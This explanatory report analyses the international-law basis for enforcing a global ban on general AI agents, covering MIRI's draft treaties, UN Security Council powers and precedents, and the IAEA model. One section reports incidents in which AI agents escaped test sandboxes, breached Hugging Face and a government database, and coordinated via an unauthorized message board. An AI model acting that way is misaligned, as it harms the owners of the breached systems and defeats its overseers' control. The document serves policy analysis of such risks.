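# Legal authorization for the coercive enforcement of a global ban on general AI agents

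## What would be banned, and what does the law allow by default?

A global ban on general AI agents would be an international rule against building or running AI systems that pursue goals on their own across many domains. Some government or company would probably break or reject the rule, and other states would then have to either tolerate the project or stop it. Coercive enforcement means stopping it without the consent of the state concerned, by anything from trade sanctions to sabotage to a military strike. International law ordinarily forbids many of these measures. Authorization is the legal act that lifts the prohibition in a given case. It is unclear who could grant it for AI, and the answer depends largely on what the ban forbids.

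### Agents and tools

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, offers a workable definition based on three properties of an AI system. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Autonomy ranges from supplying information for a person to act on to taking actions with little outside input or oversight. Generality is the range of tasks the system can handle, including tasks nobody trained it for. Intelligence is how competently it handles them. Aguirre argues that the danger lies in the combination of all three.

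Each property has a rough test. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks, or take complex actions with real effects, without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, does not. GPT-4 is strong in generality, unlike a self-driving car. A system is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best. AlphaFold meets this test, although it only predicts the shapes of proteins.

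A general AI agent is a system that is both highly autonomous and highly general, and the drafters of a ban would have to decide how intelligent such a system must be before the ban applies. The ban would not cover narrow tools, which are AI systems that do one kind of task under human direction. Aguirre's category of "Tool AI" is wider. The chapter *Engineering the future* includes quite general systems in it, provided that people keep meaningful control of them. Meaningful control requires that humans make the key decisions and that any autonomy the system has comes with a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

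The phrase "can easily be made to" in the autonomy test is awkward because it means the same trained model may count as an agent or a tool, depending on the software around it.

### What the existing drafts limit

As of December 2026, no ban is in force on general AI agents or on superintelligence, the more extreme target that most campaigners have chosen. In September, Andrea Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) was still urging governments to ban superintelligence. A bill from a US senator and a representative, summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would outlaw superintelligence in the United States and commit the country to seeking agreements against it abroad. The Associated Press reported that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial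 superintelligence*). World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in September, and Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the calls and asked for practical solutions. Talks on autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject, have not gone well either. When they ended in November, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue to another forum.

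The closest thing to a legal text is a pair of draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. The book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The November 2025 draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). No government backs either draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist.

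Both drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test for that before the system exists, so the drafts limit training instead. Training sets a model's internal numbers, called parameters, and is measured in arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Both drafts prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of additional training. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and these runs may be monitored. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train, so the ceiling is below what developers had already done by 2025. Exemptions are available for narrow tools, such as those for self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

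A limit on hardware backs up the limit on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip for data centres, must be at a site that the government has declared to the treaty's inspectors. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so a cluster small enough to go undeclared is poorly suited to a forbidden training run.

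The weakness of these thresholds is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which sixteen chips could do in a week. The drafts therefore also restrict research into better training methods and allow the treaty's officials to lower the thresholds.

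Both drafts presume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Exceeding a limit on computing operations without permission is therefore enough to establish intent to create something that could kill everybody, and the drafts' clauses on force depend on this presumption.

### If agents themselves were the object

A ban on agents could not simply reuse these numbers. People commonly make an agent by adding software that lets a finished model search the web, run programs and check its own work, which requires no training. The drafts' research restrictions expressly exempt methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The drafts also leave older models in use. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and thought it infeasible to stop people from using those whose parameters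 are already public.

The ban would therefore have to cover running AI as well as training it. Aguirre proposes a training cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times looser than MIRI's, and a cap on running of 10^20 operations per second. But that running cap is roughly the output of a hundred thousand H100s. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 keeps pace with human text processing at 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, or about one to ten H100s. Models that reason at length before answering need far more, but many agents would run on clusters that neither draft requires anyone to declare. Aguirre also would not ban agents outright. A system strong in all three properties would need a government's approval before training, and would be prohibited only if it exceeded one of the two caps.

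The older *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) comes closer to explicitly banning general AI agents. It combines a cap of 10^24 FLOP with a separate prohibition on developing or using human-level general AI and superintelligence. The prohibition would cover many agents, but it defines general AI by human-level performance and ignores autonomy, so it would also cover general systems that never act on their own. It gives inspectors no way to tell when a system falls under the prohibition.

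Banning agents rather than huge training runs makes violations harder to find and force harder to justify. A huge training run occupies a building with a heavy power supply, which satellites can find and aircraft can strike as a last resort. An agent may run on rented servers in several countries without their governments' knowledge. Evidence would have to come from logs and software, and Scher and colleagues expect controls on running AI to be more invasive than controls on training it. MIRI's drafts justify force by the risk of extinction, and that argument does not cover every assistant that can book a flight and file a tax return unasked. Drafters could restore the justification by banning only highly capable agents, but they would then have to measure capability, the problem that led MIRI to count operations.

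### The steps of coercion

Both drafts put milder measures ahead of severe ones. States outside the treaty get no AI chips from the start. Against a violator, the book draft lists trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before what it calls Protective Actions (sabotage, seizure and military attack), with an exception for emergencies. MIRI's *Summary* of the November 2025 draft describes the same progression.

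| Step | What it involves | Does it need a special legal basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of chips | Exporting states refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them | Usually not, though trade treaties may stand in the way |
| Sanctions | Governments cut trade, finance or travel | Often not; it depends on the treaties between the states |
| Asset freezes | Governments block money or property within their reach | Often, above all for property of the target state itself |
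| Cyber sabotage | Hackers corrupt a training run or wreck equipment | Yes |
| Seizure | Officers or troops take the chips | Yes, unless the chips are on the seizing state's own territory |
| Strikes | Armed forces destroy the data centre | Yes, always |

The rows differ in whether a state withholds its own cooperation or interferes with what belongs to someone else. No general rule obliges a state to sell chips or admit visitors, and refusing to do so is called retorsion, meaning an unfriendly but lawful act. A treaty can make such a refusal unlawful. After the United States cut off trade with Nicaragua in 1985, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, found that the embargo did not break the general rule against intervention. But the embargo did undermine a commercial treaty between the two countries, and to that extent it was unlawful. World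 Trade Organization rules similarly restrict chip controls, because members may not normally ban exports to one another. The rules make an exception for essential security interests, but a panel of the organization held in 2019 that a government's word alone does not settle whether the exception applies.

Sabotage is the hardest measure to classify. Most governments that have published a view treat a cyber operation as a use of force when its effects match those of a physical attack, so malware that burns out chips would probably qualify, but malware that spoils a training run without damaging the hardware might not. It could still be unlawful as an intervention, and many states would call it a breach of sovereignty, although the United Kingdom denies that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The legality of a seizure depends on where it happens. Customs officers may take smuggled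 chips in their own port under their own law. On the high seas, a ship is subject, with few exceptions, only to the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and the officers have no authority inside another country.

The legal basis for enforcement would have practical effects even for a government convinced that extinction was near, although MIRI is right that states were eliminating threats to their security long before modern treaties existed. A state that suffers an unlawful armed attack gains the right to fight back in self-defence and to ask its allies for help, which it would not have against a lawful operation. Sanctions also work poorly if banks, shipping firms and neutral governments, which take their own legal advice, refuse to apply them.

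### The default rules

International law has no police, and for most disputes, no court can bind a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction. States make the rules through treaties and custom (general practice that they follow because they regard it as law). None of the rules on coercion is specific to AI. Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, but the existing rules apply in the meantime. An analysis in the online law journal Just Security points out that the International Court of Justice has applied the ban on force to weapons of every kind, and that most international rules are general enough to cover new inventions.

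Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against each other. "Force" is usually read to mean armed force. The delegates who wrote the Charter at the San Francisco conference of 1945 rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures. An ultimatum that threatens to bomb a data centre is unlawful if the bombing itself would be.

The rule of non-intervention prohibits some forms of coercion short of armed force. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ described forbidden intervention as coercion on matters that a state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. How the rule applies to an AI ban therefore depends mostly on whether a state is still free to decide its own policy on general agents. A government that has joined the treaty has given up that freedom, so pressure to make it comply does not obviously intrude on matters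 reserved to it. A government that never joined can argue that its AI industry is its own affair. The counter-argument that no state is free to endanger all the others has moral force, but existing law only partly supports it.

Three things can make force on another state's territory lawful:

- Consent. A government may invite foreign troops in, as Mali invited the French in 2013, and what they do within the terms of the invitation does not violate that state's rights. This would help where a private laboratory defies a government that wants it closed.
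- A decision of the Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the Charter the Council may impose sanctions or authorize force once it has found a threat to the peace, and member states have bound themselves in advance, by Article 25, to carry out its decisions.
- Self-defence. Article 51 preserves this right where an armed attack occurs. The tests are strict, and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense of the words.

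A state may also take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed only to make another state stop its own unlawful act. If a party to the treaty locked out the inspectors, an injured state might suspend an aviation agreement with it or freeze its government's funds. The conditions are usually taken from a text that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply, keep its response proportionate, choose measures that are reversible as far as possible, and end them when the violation ends. The Commission left open whether states that have suffered no injury of their own may also take countermeasures.

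A state may take countermeasures only in response to a wrong, so it matters whether the target has joined the ban. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If two countries run the same general agent and only one has joined the ban, that country has breached the treaty and is open to countermeasures. Other states can respond to the non-party only with retorsion, unless they find a legal basis outside the treaty for going further. Both of MIRI's drafts nonetheless contain terms authorizing action against non-parties, but the treaty alone cannot provide that authority.

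One possible basis is a duty that binds every state, whatever treaties it has signed. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argues for an international obligation to regulate AI because it endangers humanity. If courts and governments accepted such a duty, a non-party that failed to control dangerous systems would be violating international law, and there would be an arguable case for countermeasures against it. Military force would still be unlawful without one of the three permissions. A duty to regulate AI also does not amount to a duty to ban agents altogether, since a government could say that it already regulates them.

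Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under any other treaty when the two conflict. The signatories of an AI treaty, however many there are, therefore cannot release each other from Article 2(4)'s prohibition on force in their dealings with a state outside the treaty. Whether they can agree in advance to the use of force against themselves is a harder question. Article 103 can also help enforcement. In 1992 Libya relied on an aviation security convention to resist surrendering two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. The ICJ refused to order interim protection because Libya's duty to obey a Security Council resolution appeared to override the convention. By the same logic, a Council embargo on chips would override most trade agreements.

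### Legality, legitimacy and the four routes

An enforcement measure is legal if it conforms to the rules in force, and legitimate if the people and states who have to live with it have good reason to accept it. Measures are often both, but not always. An independent commission called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo illegal but legitimate. The Security Council's sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s had a sound legal basis but steadily lost support as civilians suffered under them. Legality and legitimacy could differ widely for AI because so few countries have the chips and the companies. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that the technology is too important for a handful of companies or a small number of powerful states to settle its direction. An enforcement order from those powerful states might satisfy every rule above and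 still seem to most governments like a decision made by others.

The authority to coerce might come from four sources. The UN Security Council could declare a forbidden AI project a threat to the peace, then order sanctions or authorize force against it. A treaty body with its own inspectors could establish violations and refer the serious ones to the Council, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear cases. A post on Völkerrechtsblog argues for the kind of AI institution that might do this. An ad hoc coalition of willing states could pool its members' sanctions, intelligence and armed forces without waiting for the Council, relying on whatever rights those states already have. A single state could act alone, but if it used force without an invitation, it would have to justify that force as self-defence.

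## Could the UN Security Council order enforcement?

Of the four sources, only the Security Council can bind a state that never joined the ban, because almost every country is a UN member. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in domestic matters, but it exempts enforcement under Chapter VII, so a government could not use it as a defense. The Council could therefore order a non-party to stop building general agents and order all other states to stop supplying it with chips. So far, the Council has only debated the subject.

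### From finding to force

Under Article 39, which opens Chapter VII, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Breaches and aggression normally involve armed force, so a case against an AI project would have to rest on a threat to the peace. That finding and every measure that follows need nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. A permanent member's abstention does not block a decision, a practice that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1971. Even if all five permanent members vote in favor, they need four votes from the other ten members, who serve two-year terms.

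The Council can then call for provisional measures under Article 40, such as pausing a training run while inspectors examine it. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force, including cutting trade, transport and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". This 1945 wording suits AI fairly well, because the Council could order states to stop selling chips to a violator and to make cloud companies close the accounts on which an agent runs. Article 41 also allows measures it does not list. In 1993 the Council created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and the tribunal's appeal judges later held that Article 41 gave the Council the power to do so.

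Article 42 allows the Council to take action by air, sea or land forces if it considers that milder measures would be inadequate or have proved inadequate, so it does not have to try sanctions first.

Article 25 obliges members to carry out what the Council "decides", but usually not what it "urges". Article 48 repeats the duty to comply and lets the Council impose it on only some members. That would suit a chip embargo, because a few countries make nearly all the important equipment. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the advanced processors but has no UN seat, although it has voluntarily followed the Council's sanctions on North Korea. The duty falls on governments, which must each use their own laws to make companies comply.

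### Why the Council relies on volunteers

Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, member states were to sign agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal. A committee of the permanent members' military chiefs was to direct them. The Cold War began before any state signed, and none has signed since. UN peacekeepers are not a substitute, because governments lend them mission by mission and they normally deploy with the consent of the country that receives them.

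The Council therefore authorizes willing states to act. It usually permits them to use "all necessary means" towards a stated goal, a phrase everyone understands to include force. No state has to take part, and perhaps none would against a well-defended country. The states that do take part choose the targets and the timing, and the Council learns what they did from their reports. Few air forces could destroy a protected data centre far from their own borders, so in practice only the United States and perhaps two or three other states could act on an authorization to strike one.

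### Could building an agent be a threat to the peace?

The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council has applied the term well beyond imminent invasion. In January 1992 its members declared that instability with economic, social, humanitarian and ecological causes had become a threat to peace and security, and that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was also a threat.

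In resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council treated every act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. In resolution 1540, in 2004, it made the same finding about the proliferation of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and ordered all states to keep them from private groups. Investigators had exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear equipment, and the Council was worried about what a private group might do with the technology, though none had just carried out an attack. In 2014 the Council went further and found, in resolution 2177, that the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which had killed about 2,600 people, was a threat to the peace. A record 134 states co-sponsored the resolution.

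The Security Council probably has the legal power to find that a dangerous general agent is a threat to the peace, since such an agent resembles the threats addressed in Resolutions 1540 and 2177. Resolution 1540 supports the argument that a technology can threaten the peace before anyone misuses it. Resolution 2177 supports the argument that a threat needs no hostile intent, which matters because a developer who loses control of an agent may have meant no harm. Judges would be unlikely to object, since the Yugoslavia tribunal called the threat to the peace "more of a political concept" and required only that the Council stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

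The precedents offer weaker support for coercion. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII over Ebola, and it mostly asked states to send help and lift travel restrictions. Resolution 1540 dealt with weapons that treaties already restricted, whereas companies sell general agents to the public. The resolution also defines a non-state actor as someone who acts without the lawful authority of any state. A company with a government licence would not meet that definition, so a similar resolution for AI would apply to rogue laboratories but not to national projects.

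The Council also does not act on every new danger brought before it. In December 2021, twelve members voted for a draft resolution on the security risks of climate change, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

The Council could plausibly describe a system able to run a cyberattack across several countries as a threat to the peace, but it would struggle to say the same of an everyday assistant, and a ban on all general agents covers both. It could borrow the presumption of intent from MIRI's drafts, but nine of its members would have to agree that the limit it rests on was in the right place.

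### The complaint that the Council makes laws

The Security Council usually responds to a crisis in a particular place. In resolutions 1373 and 1540, however, it set general rules for every state with no end date, and critics complained that it was acting as a world legislator. Several of the duties in resolution 1373 came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that was not yet in force because too few states had ratified it. The Council's fifteen members thus imposed duties on all states that most had not yet agreed to. Before the vote on resolution 1540, India told the Council that it would not accept outside norms on matters that belonged to its parliament. Others resented that the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, were writing rules that did not restrict their own arsenals.

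Defenders reply that nothing in Article 41 limits the Council to single crises, and that a general threat may require general rules. The members adopted both resolutions unanimously, and the objectors largely complied. India, for example, passed a law against the spread of these weapons in 2005. Practice has more or less settled the legal question, and the remaining objection is about legitimacy.

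That complaint would be much harder to answer for AI. Resolution 1540 required governments to outlaw private possession of weapons that hardly any of them tolerated anyway. A ban on general agents would require them to close down a lawful industry and give up the technology themselves. The Council has never banned a civilian technology worldwide. Its position would be easier to defend if most states had already agreed to the ban in a treaty. The Council could then adopt the treaty's definitions and extend them to the few states that had stayed out, so it would still be legislating, but only for a minority.

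### Iraq and Libya

The standard model of authorized force is resolution 678 of November 1990, which the Council adopted nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It authorized the states working with Kuwait's government to use all necessary means if Iraq did not meet the Council's earlier demands, above all withdrawal, by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. The coalition began bombing two days after the deadline.

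A deadline gives the target a last chance to comply, which makes a vote for force easier. It would work less well against an AI project, because a developer with six weeks' warning could copy a model's parameters and carry them out of the building on a disk, whereas Iraq could not hide its occupation of Kuwait. Resolution 678 also gave the coalition the goal of restoring peace and security "in the area", a phrase loose enough for the United States and Britain to rely on it again in 2003.

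After the war, the Council imposed disarmament on Iraq through resolution 687 of April 1991. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and give up any attempt to build nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it had and where. A new UN commission could inspect those places and any others it chose, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Sanctions stayed in force until Iraq complied.

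The limit on missiles is the part most like a ban on agents, because it allowed some technology and banned other technology of the same kind. Iraq kept building the short-range missiles it was allowed to have, and in early 2003 inspectors found that one model had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests, which was over the limit. They ordered its destruction, and Iraq began to comply. A developer allowed to build narrow tools could also gradually exceed a limit, but inspectors would have no equivalent of a flight test to reveal it.

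Iraq also found it very hard to prove that it had no weapons left. It had secretly destroyed many in 1991 without keeping adequate records, so inspectors could never confirm the destruction. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles. Proving that nobody has kept a copy of a deleted model would be harder still, since a copy fits in a pocket. The Council obtained such sweeping terms because Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept them to get a ceasefire.

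Some Council members now distrust this kind of mandate because of how NATO used one in Libya. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. It authorized all necessary measures to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. NATO bombed for seven months, until rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Russia, China, India, Brazil and South Africa complained that NATO had turned the protection of civilians into a change of government, and a committee of the British parliament reached much the same conclusion in 2016. NATO governments answered that civilians were in danger for as long as Gaddafi's forces kept attacking. Russia cited Libya when it and China vetoed a resolution on Syria in October 2011.

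An AI mandate would invite the same dispute over its scope. Authorization to use "all necessary measures to end the development of general agents" could cover the data centre, the power station that supplies it, the engineers who could rebuild it, and even the government that pays them.

### What an AI resolution would have to contain

| Part | Possible content | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
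| Finding | Building or running general agents in breach of the ban is a threat to the peace | Resolution 1540 |
| Obligations | Every state outlaws such agents; a named state stops a named project and gives up the chips | Resolution 1540 for every state, 687 for the named one |
| Inspection | Inspectors enter any site they choose, read logs and question staff | Resolution 687 |
| Limits on force | Listed facilities only, after a deadline, without occupation, with reports to the Council | Resolution 678 for the deadline, 1973 for the ban on occupation |
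| End date | All coercive measures lapse on a fixed date unless the Council renews them | Most peacekeeping mandates |

A definition of a forbidden agent written into the resolution itself would be out of date within months. The Council's sanctions on North Korea avoid a similar problem by referring to technical lists of forbidden goods, which a committee of Council members can add to. A similar committee could keep the thresholds for AI current, but these committees work by consensus, so any member could stall an update.

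If the resolution allowed states to freeze the assets of companies or researchers, those targeted would also need a way to contest the decision. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measures against a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's terrorism list, because nobody had given him a hearing or shown him the evidence.

Members who feared another Libya would probably insist on two votes, one to impose sanctions and a later one on whether to authorize force. The Council can make clear that the first resolution does not authorize force by stating that it acts under Article 41, as it did in its sanctions resolutions on North Korea. Requiring a second vote would delay any use of force and give members another chance to block it. Members who wanted force available at once would have to accept a narrow list of targets, which would be of little use against an agent that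 had moved to rented servers in another country.

Choosing an end date involves a similar trade-off. Measures without one continue until the Council votes to lift them, and any permanent member can veto that. The sanctions on Iraq lasted from 1990 to 2003 partly because the United States and Britain opposed lifting them. If the measures have an end date, any permanent member can end them by vetoing their renewal, as Russia did in 2024 to the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. A short end date is probably better for force, where the danger is that a mandate expands. Inspection needs a longer one, since a developer might otherwise wait for inspections to end.

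### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency. The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* describes a debate about both benefits and risks. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse" and that the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people.

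The United States itself convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI, in December 2024. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, also lists two informal meetings, one on disinformation and hate speech and one on safe and trustworthy AI. South Korea's president chaired an open debate in September 2025. According to the United Nations, Britain's David Lammy told that debate that the only way forward was "resilience", which falls short of control.

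On 23 September 2026, under France's presidency, the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Incidents involving AI agents had given it a reason to do so. In May, OpenAI's agents were involved in an incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software. In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organizations' real systems during similar tests.

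*From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI had described how the agents in the Hugging Face case coordinated through an unauthorized message board. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that in June an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

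Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the scientific panel, told the Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). The incidents support at least part of this claim, since agents crossed borders and entered a government's system, and their makers failed to contain them. The Council could therefore base a finding under Article 39 at least partly on actual events. But the incidents fell far short of war or mass death, and no state accused another of an attack.

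The agents in these incidents came from American companies, so a resolution based on this evidence would first target the industry of a permanent member. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also told the Council that the company had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because comparable American ones were more restricted, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Unless a ban left defenders with adequate narrow tools, some governments would vote against it for that reason alone.

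The guests' requests, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), stopped short of enforcement. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. Verification would be the most useful of these to a future ban, because the Council cannot credibly accuse a state of running a forbidden agent if nobody can check whether it is doing so.

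### Where the permanent members stand

France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation. The argument follows the logic of resolution 1540 and is probably the easiest legal path to a finding. But it does not single out general agents. A narrow tool for designing proteins might spread dangerous biological knowledge just as well, and the argument would not cover an agent that escaped its owner's control but had no such knowledge.

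Britain supported France. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies themselves were admitting that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He also argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to support the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain has moved well beyond "resilience", but standards and a principle do not amount to a Chapter VII order.

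The United States rejected the direction of the meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure, and that his government wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits. He warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. His objection goes beyond any one draft or definition and would apply to a binding Council decision on AI, which is about the strongest form of global governance that exists.

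China appears to want common rules under the UN much more than it wants anyone to enforce them by coercion. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries, and the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN. But Fu also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and he objected to exclusive groups that force others to take sides, arguing that they slow technical progress and hurt small countries most. He presented the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai that China promoted, as a platform open to all, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). At another Council debate, on 24 November, he opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, as Xinhua reported in *Humanity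 should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Sabotaging a foreign data centre to enforce a ban would fit that description.

Russia has given the fullest reasons for doubting that the Council should handle AI at all. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states have too much influence in the Council and would use it to impose an approach that protects their own lead, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to have a say. He preferred to leave AI-assisted cyberattacks to the UN's standing process on information security, and autonomous weapons to the Geneva expert group, which had just agreed a report by consensus. *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, covers the speech in detail.

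Repkin agreed that human control is the main safeguard but said that each state decides what form that control takes, and that any international dialogue must rest on consensus. A consensus rule would let every state block a decision, which is the opposite of how Chapter VII works. Russia's veto makes its concern for the unheard majority somewhat suspect, but the complaint about seats is fair, and many governments without a veto share it.

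Britain, China and Russia all speak of human control, but Russia lets each government decide what form that control takes, and a global ban would remove that choice.

*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published by the Center on International Cooperation, finds that the implications of AI for threats to the peace under Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The Council also has no regular access to technical expertise, and it was built to deal with identifiable actors, while conflicts involving AI often turn on private companies and systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a new Council body for AI, so the paper recommends adapting existing arrangements, with regular briefings and a clearer account of when AI meets the test of Article 39.

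That advice is sensible and would take little effort to follow. If members agreed in advance which kinds of agent and behavior would justify a finding, they would not have to invent the test in a crisis. The Center on International Cooperation also suggests that repeated Council debates on ideas such as "meaningful human control" help to form customary law. Customary law forms only when states behave alike because they think the law requires it, so this seems optimistic while the United States rejects global governance and Russia leaves each state to decide what human control means.

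The permanent members are closest to agreement on misuse by private groups. Fu called for a firm crackdown on terrorists and criminal gangs that abuse AI, France's argument rests largely on the spread of dangerous expertise, and Amodei described narrow agreements designed so that no country would oppose them. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540, requiring every state to stop unlicensed groups from building dangerous agents, might therefore pass if the United States could accept it as a measure against crime. It would not cover government-licensed projects, which are likely to include those with the most computing power.

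## What can a treaty body do when it finds a violation?

A treaty could cover the government-licensed projects that a resolution against private groups would not cover, and create a permanent staff to check on them. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It can find that a government has broken its nuclear commitments and report it to the Security Council, but it cannot order sanctions or use force.

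### The procedure in the IAEA Statute

The promises come mainly from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Every party except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agrees to give up nuclear weapons and to sign a safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that that party's nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

Article XII.C of the Statute of the IAEA sets out the steps that follow a suspected breach. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 governments. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and reports the case to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Diplomats and journalists call this report a referral. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*,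 points out that the word wrongly implies a handover. The Board keeps working on the case, and the Council is free to ignore the report.

The Board makes this finding by simple majority, and no member has a veto. At least ten seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects 22 others, taking regional balance into account. An accused state may sit on the Board and vote on its own case, as Iraq did in 1991.

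If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance from the agency or its members and call for the return of materials and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the full membership can also suspend a persistent violator's rights by a two-thirds vote. The Statute contains no stronger penalties. Its drafters expected the agency to mainly supply countries with nuclear material and assistance, so the penalties hurt only a state that depends on that support.

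Under Article III.B.4, the agency must also notify the Council of any question that arises from its work and falls within the Council's competence, even without a finding of non-compliance. An AI treaty would need a similar provision, because an agent might escape and endanger other countries before anyone had shown that a government was at fault.

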